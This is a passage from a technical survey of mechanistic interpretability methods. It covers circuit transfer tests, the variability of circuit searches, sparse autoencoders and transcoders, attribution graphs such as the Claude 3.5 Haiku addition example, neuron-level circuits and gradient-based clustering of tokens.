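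A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on a circuit's own band remained. It disappeared when the researchers used zeros as replacement values, but zeroing also left the larger models close to chance, so there was little performance left to compare. In a separate test, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the copied prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as within a single band. But this worked best late in the network, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The test therefore shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence of how they compute it.

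### Could the tests have detected a difference?

A result like this is only convincing if the same tests would have detected two separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case where they knew the answer. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to look up the answer for that token in a table memorised during training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

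Seven of the models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules depended on different parts of the network. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised table, while ablating the MLP layers there did the reverse. The researchers searched for circuits only in these six.

| | Same rule | Different rules |
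|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap (Jaccard) | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy when a circuit is tested on the other search's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −6%. The tests can therefore tell mechanisms apart, at least when they are as cleanly separated as these. Mechanisms in a large pretrained model may share components or compete on the same prompt, and the control does not show that the tests would detect this.

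### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These comparisons also depend on which connections the test leaves intact. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components and the circuit includes three of those connections. An edge-level evaluation keeps the three and ablates the other 97. A source-level evaluation keeps all 100, including the 97 that the search excluded, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

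Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this can matter by testing the core both ways. Its measured accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model's core is badly incomplete, recovering only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy by itself, but source-level evaluation makes it look almost perfect.

The 85 points are an extreme case. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 88% accuracy at edge level on their own bands, so changing the test could have added at most 12 points on average. The danger is greatest for small or incomplete circuits, and for comparisons. Two circuits can include the same heads but different connections between them. A source-level test would keep much the same connections for both and could score them as equal even if their selected edges had different functions.

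### Why a search can return many circuits

One reason for the variety is that more than one circuit may meet the criteria for a good circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with only two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

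Each of those circuits also had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations. A person could describe XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both descriptions give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps, and a researcher can often match either set of steps to the same neurons. This one network had about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation.

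As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of combinations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks on tasks with only four basic inputs, and a varied set of prompts should rule out more candidates. But the problem also occurs in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes two circuits that both answer every indirect-object prompt correctly but overlap by only 4.1%.

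Whether this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that any explanation will do for predicting or controlling a model, as long as it works reliably. Finding out which steps the model takes, however, requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

Circuits can also differ because of noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, even though the effects were exact. With EAP's gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. A few prompts can therefore determine whether an edge close to the cut-off is included in the circuit.

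They measured the consequences by bootstrapping, drawing new datasets of the same size from the original so that some prompts repeat and others drop out. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from 100 such datasets had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one indirect-object circuit had an overlap of 0.07 with the most typical one. But those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the overlap is low partly because bad circuits differ from one another.

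Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. They add that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, because more data or better estimates might reduce it. Bootstrapping also provides a useful baseline for comparing variants. If two searches on the same variant overlap by 0.56, an overlap of 0.5 between different variants is very little evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

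### Families of prompts

Some circuits group by the form of the prompt, which would not happen if the differences between them were random noise. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) finds a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. Its method, ACC++, needs no patching or contrast prompts. It works backwards from the components that directly affect the answer's logit to trace what makes each attention head attend where it does.

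Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, its score for attending from token $d$ to token $s$ is

$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_s).$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at tokens $d$ and $s$, and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. The sum splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so the method can calculate what each earlier component contributes along each direction. It removes the most important contributions one by one until the head's attention to $s$ falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that supplied them.

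In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear families according to the order of the names. The circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" belongs to one family, and the circuit for the same sentence with "John and Mary" belongs to the other. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead grouped by wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Because the groups for the same task can differ between models, an analyst can't reuse one model's groups for another.

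Both GPT-2 small families use name mover head 9.9, but the head receives different information in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that label would be wrong, and the head relies on more general cues about the sentence's structure. A circuit that lists only heads would not show this difference. The difference fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that the S-inhibition heads send a strong signal about position, since swapping the names changes their positions.

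A language model wrote those descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed their statistical test. The method also cannot trace what caused an MLP layer's output. More importantly for counting mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the study did not test whether circuits from one family work on the other. In their own work, frequency bands had a consistent effect on the edges but no clear effect on function. The different inputs to head 9.9 are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than those edge effects, but a transfer test would still be worth running.

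### What a transfer test can settle

The studies of task variants and word frequency mostly changed different things, which is why they seem to disagree. Rai and colleagues changed the form or complexity of the prompt, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the form fixed and changed how common the words were. The two studies agree on the task they nearly share. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

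The disagreement is about what edge overlap means. In the study of task variants, circuit pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, which Rai and colleagues count as supporting evidence for different mechanisms. But circuits from different frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only 0.37 on average, yet their band-specific edges were almost interchangeable. In the first study, overlap also did not separate pairs that transferred one way (median 0.55) from pairs that transferred both ways (median 0.54). Transfer tests should be the deciding evidence, because they measure whether one circuit can replace the other.

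They still need careful reading:

| Result | Possible explanations | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers both ways | One mechanism, or circuits large enough to contain several | Repeat with smaller circuits |
| Transfers one way | One mechanism includes the other, or one circuit is incomplete | Enlarge the circuit that failed |
| Transfers neither way | Different mechanisms, or an unreliable search | Test transfer between repeated searches on the same variant |

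One-way transfer is the easiest result to overinterpret. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. On subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so this explanation does not directly apply to their 86 one-way pairs. But a fixed size can leave one circuit incomplete if its variant needs more edges.

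Successful transfer can also be misleading. The mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding works on both tasks, although they appear to use different mechanisms. Circuits may also transfer because they consist largely of general-purpose parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers six tasks and five models, and found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Each circuit is therefore worth testing on an unrelated task as well. If it works there too, its success on a second variant is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

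An analyst can run the search at least three times per group of prompts, keep the edges that appear in most runs, and test each resulting circuit on every group at edge level. If the circuits don't transfer between groups, the analyst can check further, as in the positive control, by ablating the parts found only in the first group's circuit, then those found only in the second's. If each ablation harms performance only on the corresponding group, the model very probably uses different mechanisms for the two groups. If neither ablation does much harm, backup components may be compensating, and the test is inconclusive.

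## Tracing a single output through learned features

Heads and neurons often have several functions, so researchers who want a more readable circuit first train an auxiliary network to express the model's activations as features. They then trace an output through those features. Only the tracing requires a target behaviour.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

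$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x).$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is never negative. The vector $b$ is a constant, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the features don't capture. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 features per dimension.

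Training runs the model on a large body of text and adjusts both the directions and the rule that calculates the $f_i$. In its usual form, it minimises

$$\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to have many features active at once.

Suppose an activation has only two dimensions and equals (3, 4), and the dictionary contains "city" at (1, 0), "Texas" at (0, 1) and "city in Texas" at (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can write the activation as 3 times "city" plus 4 times "Texas", or as 5 times "city in Texas". Both are exact, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and only $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single, more specific feature. The penalty also makes features too weak. With only "city in Texas" active at strength $f$, the loss is $(5-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is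 smallest at $f=5-\lambda/2$ instead of 5.

This loss uses no output token or contrast prompt, so the analyst need not know what the model will do with the text. They still choose the text, the layer, the dictionary size and $\lambda$. After training, a person or a language model labels each feature from the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes.

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder captures more of the computation because it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features replace the MLP's own non-linear step, so researchers can directly calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

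Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to many layers. Each feature $i$ reads the residual stream at one layer, $\ell_i$, and has a separate output vector $d_i^{\ell}$ for that layer's MLP and every later one. If $a_i$ is the feature's activation, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{i:\ \ell_i\le \ell} a_i\,d_i^{\ell},$$

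and training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\|d_i\|\,a_i\bigr),$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP's real output, $d_i$ joins all of feature $i$'s output vectors, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty hardly grows once a feature is strongly active. It therefore comes closer to counting active features than to adding up their strengths.

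Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model the company released in October 2024. The largest had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. They estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. Each model needs this training only once, and an analyst can then study any number of prompts.

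### Scoring features against a metric

Most features active on a prompt have little effect on any particular answer. To find the ones that matter, Marks and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders throughout the model and treat every feature and error term as a node in a graph. They estimate each node's effect with integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, and keep the nodes and edges whose effects exceed a threshold. This step requires a target, which is the quantity whose gradient they calculate. For subject–verb agreement, it can be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

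Marks and colleagues tested these circuits on four kinds of sentence. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. With circuits made of neurons, it took roughly 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for half. But the comparison favours features in two ways. The researchers scored only the later two thirds of each circuit, since early features respond to specific words that may not occur in the test sentences. The feature circuits also included error terms, which are whole vectors and can each carry much more information than one neuron. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

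The circuits were readable, however. For a sentence such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", some features detect that "girls" is plural and promote plural verbs. Others detect where the clause about the teacher ends and help carry the plural signal past it to the verb. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues studied a small version of the circuit, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so their account covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

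### Removing an unwanted cue

Readable features also let a person edit a model by choosing which ones to remove. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the right answer perfectly, and the classifiers learned to rely on it.

In their method, called SHIFT, someone inspects the features in the classifier's circuit, switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task and, optionally, retrains the final layer on the same biased data. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia-70M's circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma-2-2B's. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50%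 means the classifier did not rely on gender.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After retraining, both classifiers did as well as ones trained on balanced data, although their training data included no male nurses or female professors. Switching off random features changed almost nothing. The researchers abandoned the same experiment with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

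This is one of the better demonstrations that features are useful, because the test doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the circuit convincing. But the case was favourable, because the researchers had designed the task around gender and so knew what they were likely to find. A subtler cue might be harder to recognise in a list of features.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in its current form, explains how a model produced one output on one prompt. Its construction has seven steps:

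1. **Replace the MLPs.** Use the transcoder's predicted outputs in place of the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model made of features and the original attention heads.
2. **Add the errors.** Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one.
3. **Freeze the rest.** Fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors of layer normalisation at their values on this prompt.
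4. **Choose the output.** Pick one or more of the possible next tokens.
5. **Calculate the edges.** Find how much each feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the chosen output.
6. **Prune the graph.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
7. **Label and test.** Group similar features by hand, then alter them in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

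The second step is necessary because the replacement model is not accurate enough by itself. The best one for an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original only half the time, in a test limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly and with no more than 80% confidence. Adding the errors makes the two models agree exactly, but the errors are defined to do this, so the agreement is not evidence that the models compute the answer in the same way.

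Freezing makes the effects linear. The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is its activation times a fixed weight:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\ell})^{\top}J_{\ell}\,e_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, and $J_{\ell}$ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a signal from layer $\ell$ to $t$. The total input to $t$ is the sum of all incoming effects. If a feature receives 3 from "Texas", 1.5 from "capital", −1 from a competing feature and 0.5 from an error term, its total input is 4. The graph therefore predicts that removing "Texas" would leave an input of 1, which might be too little to activate the feature.

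Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning first takes the size of each effect, ignoring its sign, and divides it by the total entering the same node. If $A$ now denotes the table of these proportions, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose "Texas" supplies half the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 60% of the input to the logit of "Austin". That path contributes 0.3. If "Texas" also supplies 10% of the logit's input directly, its total influence is 0.4. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the chosen output, so a different choice of output can give a different graph. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

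*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library that automates most of these steps for models of up to 14 billion parameters, if suitable transcoders exist. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. It can also explain a logit difference, such as "Mary" minus "John". A version on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, requires no programming. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the library to models that also process images. One graph for a simple question took 20 minutes to produce on an H100.

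### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly answered "95". Their graph of the computation has several parallel paths. In one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. In others, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Features late in the network combine the two kinds of information to give 95.

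The feature for a pair of digits is a necessary intermediate step. A feature's input is a sum of what it receives from each number. Write $p(x,y)$ for the input when the digits are $x$ and $y$. Then

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3)=p(1,3)+p(2,4).$$

A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits, and the model first needs something like a lookup table.

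To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model.

| Reversed features | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider range |

Reversing "ends in 6" also suppressed the later last-digit features but hardly affected those for rough size. Reversing the size features had the opposite effect. The wrong answers in the second and third rows both begin with 9, so size information still reached the output. This is good evidence that the model calculates the size and the last digit separately.

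The exact wrong digits are harder to explain. The model would answer 98 if it had added 9 to itself, but by the same logic the next answer should be 92, not 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

They also mislabelled some of these features at first. The text that activated the "6 plus 9" feature made it look like a feature for sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition. A feature such as "harmful request" has too many possible inputs to check this way.

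### What the interventions can confirm

Some results of these tests are guaranteed in advance. In the standard procedure, researchers change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, then let the model run from there with its attention patterns still frozen. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, and B reads at the chosen layer, suppressing A must change B as predicted, because the graph and the test use the same weights. The informative results are the effects further downstream, especially the change in the model's answer.

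Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same change in the original 18-layer model and its replacement model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, which makes long chains of features less reliable than short ones.

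The replacement model can also leave out steps that the original model takes. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, with an average path length of 2.3 instead of 3.7. But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph omits this interaction.

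### How often the method works

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who developed attribution graphs, informally estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the many prompts they tried. They also say that their published examples are successes and reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason for failure is that too much of the computation ends up in the error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and no readable meaning. For a simple prompt on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features alone, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders. The method did much worse on a prompt with garbled spelling and random capitals that asked for password-stealing software. An auditor might most want an explanation for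 unusual text like this. Claude refused the request, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the output. Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. A contrast prompt is useful here too, but the analyst must again suspect what is missing.

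### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing the attention patterns means that a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that information's position. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", an induction head finds "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" before. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" in the output, and omits the role of the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

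An attention score depends on two tokens, so it is natural to explain it with pairs of features, one at each token. With 235 features active at each token, a single head has about 55,000 pairs for one score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through these interactions and add them to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few readable directions that make a head's query match a key. ACC++, the method Franco and colleagues used to find families of indirect-object prompts, does not use trained features.

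Another option is to simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to remove most of its attention connections. Across ten graphs, 90% of the total attribution could then be reached with 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. But these graphs explain the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

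These methods are not yet standard. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, still treats attention patterns as constants and leaves explaining them to future work.

### Features that split or change

The sparsity penalty can favour narrow features over general ones, as in the earlier "city in Texas" example. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature responds in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for American cities might fail to respond to New York because New York has its own feature.

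Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude output "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with that word, and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the model better, had even narrower features. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes the final diagram partly a matter of judgement.

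The loss also doesn't determine a single correct dictionary. Two training runs with different random starting values can reach similar losses with different features, and a larger dictionary may split the same concept differently. A claim that depends on one narrow feature is therefore weak until a second dictionary supports it. If intervening on a feature changes the answer, that is still evidence about the model, however the feature is labelled.

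### Circuits made of neurons

All these problems come from the learned dictionary, so the model's own neurons might be a workable alternative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are.

An MLP layer calculates thousands of neuron activations, passing each through a non-linear function, then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier work had often treated the numbers in this mixed output as "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, which made circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that freezes the non-linear steps and needs only one backward pass. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those neurons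 removed nearly all of the behaviour. This was about as good as a circuit of autoencoder features, but it needed no extra training and had no error terms.

They then repeated a case study by Lindsey and colleagues, who had given Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Claude's graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

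Arora and colleagues traced a similar question in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups matching those in Claude. Changing the strength of any one of five of these groups altered the model's top answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

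The two-step account is more credible because similar results came from two different models and two different kinds of unit. But the researchers knew the six groups beforehand and left out 234 of the 257 neurons, so a new behaviour without a known answer would be a harder test. Ameisen and colleagues also found that transcoder features were clearly better than neurons on measures of readability and graph quality. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison selected neurons by activity rather than by estimated effect on the output.

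In a larger study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of neurons have the same function across many prompts. They scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on the model's own top prediction for ten million prompts, then grouped neurons that were often important together. One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Ablating these six changed the output considerably, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are important on many kinds of text, while ablating the other 86,006 in those layers, gave a median of only 0.053.

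The rest of the network was still running in that test, so it shows only that the six neurons can replace the MLPs in their own layers. By this standard, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. On the remaining prompts, the model may spread its computation over more neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

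## Grouping text by shared computation without naming a behaviour

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, so the analyst must first choose a prompt. Researchers can find behaviours that nobody has thought of by starting from a large body of ordinary text. For each token, they record what the model used to predict it, then group the tokens with similar records. If one group consists of numbers that continue a list, the model probably has some way of counting.

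The calculation still needs a target, which is the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Because the text already contains that token, researchers can run the same calculation on thousands of unrelated sentences without deciding which behaviour each one illustrates.

### Quanta discovery from gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, introduced this approach while studying why larger models predict text better. They conjectured that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, roughly in order of usefulness, and that larger models simply learn more of them. Predictions that rely on the same quantum should then leave similar traces in the model. Their method has four steps:

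1. **Choose tokens the model predicts well.** They took 10,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats. This means it gave the right token a probability of more than 90%.
2. **Calculate a gradient for each token.** The gradient gives the rate at which the loss on that token would change if each weight changed. They left out the weights that encode tokens, turn the final vector into logits or belong to layer normalisation.
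3. **Compare every pair of gradients.** They used cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients.
4. **Group the tokens.** Spectral clustering divides them so that similarities within groups are high relative to similarities between groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, which was 400 in the main examples.

If $g_i$ is the gradient for token $i$, the similarities are

$$C_{ij}=\frac{g_i^{\top}g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|},\qquad S_{ij}=1-\frac{\arccos C_{ij}}{\pi}.$$

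The second formula converts the cosine into a number between 0 and 1 for clustering. The method assumes that weights have sizeable gradients in the parts of the model a prediction relies on and near-zero gradients elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues describe this as a crude proxy for shared mechanisms.

They kept only confident, correct predictions because when a model cannot predict a token, there is no successful mechanism to find. They also removed many tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the text, since these are common and clustered poorly.

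The filter would remove a typical sentence from the Mary and John task, the most-studied task in circuit research, before the clustering step, because GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of about 49% on average, a loss of about 0.7 nats. It would also remove any text on which the model confidently writes something unexpected, although an auditor might care most about such text. Shilov and colleagues avoided this restriction in their study of neuron groups by using the model's own top prediction as the target.

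### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose a model has only three weights. The first helps it count, the second helps it output "3", and the third helps it recall the term "MP3". The gradients below are invented.

| Sample | Text so far | Next token | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1, Step 2, Step | 3 | (4, 3, 0) |
| 2 | Step 5, Step 6, Step | 7 | (5, 0, 0) |
| 3 | He listened to it as an MP | 3 | (0, 3, 4) |
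| 4 | She saved the song as an MP | 3 | (0, 4, 3) |

For samples 1 and 2, the cosine is $(4\times5)/(5\times5)=0.8$, which the second formula converts to 0.80. The other pairs work the same way:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| **2** | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 |
| **4** | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |

There are two natural ways to divide these samples into two groups. Sorting them by the predicted token leaves sample 2 by itself. Sorting them by the kind of task puts the two lists together and the two MP3 sentences together. The similarities between groups add up to 1.80 in the division by token and 2.28 in the division by task, so an algorithm that only minimised this total would choose the division by token. But a single sample always has few links to cut. Spectral clustering corrects for this by approximately minimising

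$$\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)}+\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)},$$

where $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total similarity between the groups, and $\text{vol}(A)$ adds up the similarities of each member of $A$ to every other sample. The division by token now scores $1.80/1.80+1.80/6.18=1.29$. The division by task scores $2.28/3.88+2.28/4.10=1.14$, which is lower, so the algorithm groups the two lists together even though their next tokens differ.

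Sample 1 also relies on the weight that outputs "3", as do the MP3 sentences. The method cannot record this overlap because each token can belong to only one group. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that assuming each prediction depends on a single quantum is probably unrealistic.

### What the groups contained

The main experiment used the smallest Pythia model available at the time, which has 19 million weights, not counting those that encode and output tokens. Many but not all groups showed a coherent behaviour. In one, the predicted token was a number that continued a sequence, and the number varied between examples. Most groups involved predicting one particular token, but usually for a consistent reason.

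Michaud and colleagues also applied the method to TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. One group consisted of the word "time" after "Once upon a". Other groups contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later", quotation marks at the start of someone's reply, and nouns that had already appeared in the story. These are real regularities, but an analyst could have guessed most of them.

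To test the method against a known answer, they trained a small network on 500 artificial subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones, which supports the basic idea. But the size of a group is a poor measure of how often a model uses a skill. On logarithmic plots against rank, the subtasks' true frequencies had a slope of −1.4, while the group sizes had a slope of about −1.1. In the language model, the slope for group sizes was −1.24, while their theory predicts −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is weak support for the theory.

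Comparing 10,000 gradients with one another involves about 50 million pairs, which took a few hours on an Nvidia A100 chip even for this tiny model. Michaud and colleagues call their method "neither very principled nor scalable". The groups also show only which predictions may belong together, not how the model makes them.

### From groups to circuits

Marks and colleagues added that explanation by finding a feature circuit for each group. They worked with Pythia-70M and the Pile, and tried five kinds of record:

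| Record for each token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Activations | The values that the model's components produced |
| Feature activations | Which autoencoder features were active, and how strongly |
| Effects of activations | How much each value contributed to predicting the next token |
| Effects of features | How much each feature contributed |
| Loss gradients | How the loss would respond to each weight |

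Grouping text by which features are active can give different results from grouping it by how those features affect the model's prediction. A feature for legal language may be active throughout a court judgment without helping the model predict the next "to". Grouping by activations could therefore sort text by subject, whereas grouping by effects should put more weight on what the prediction depended on.

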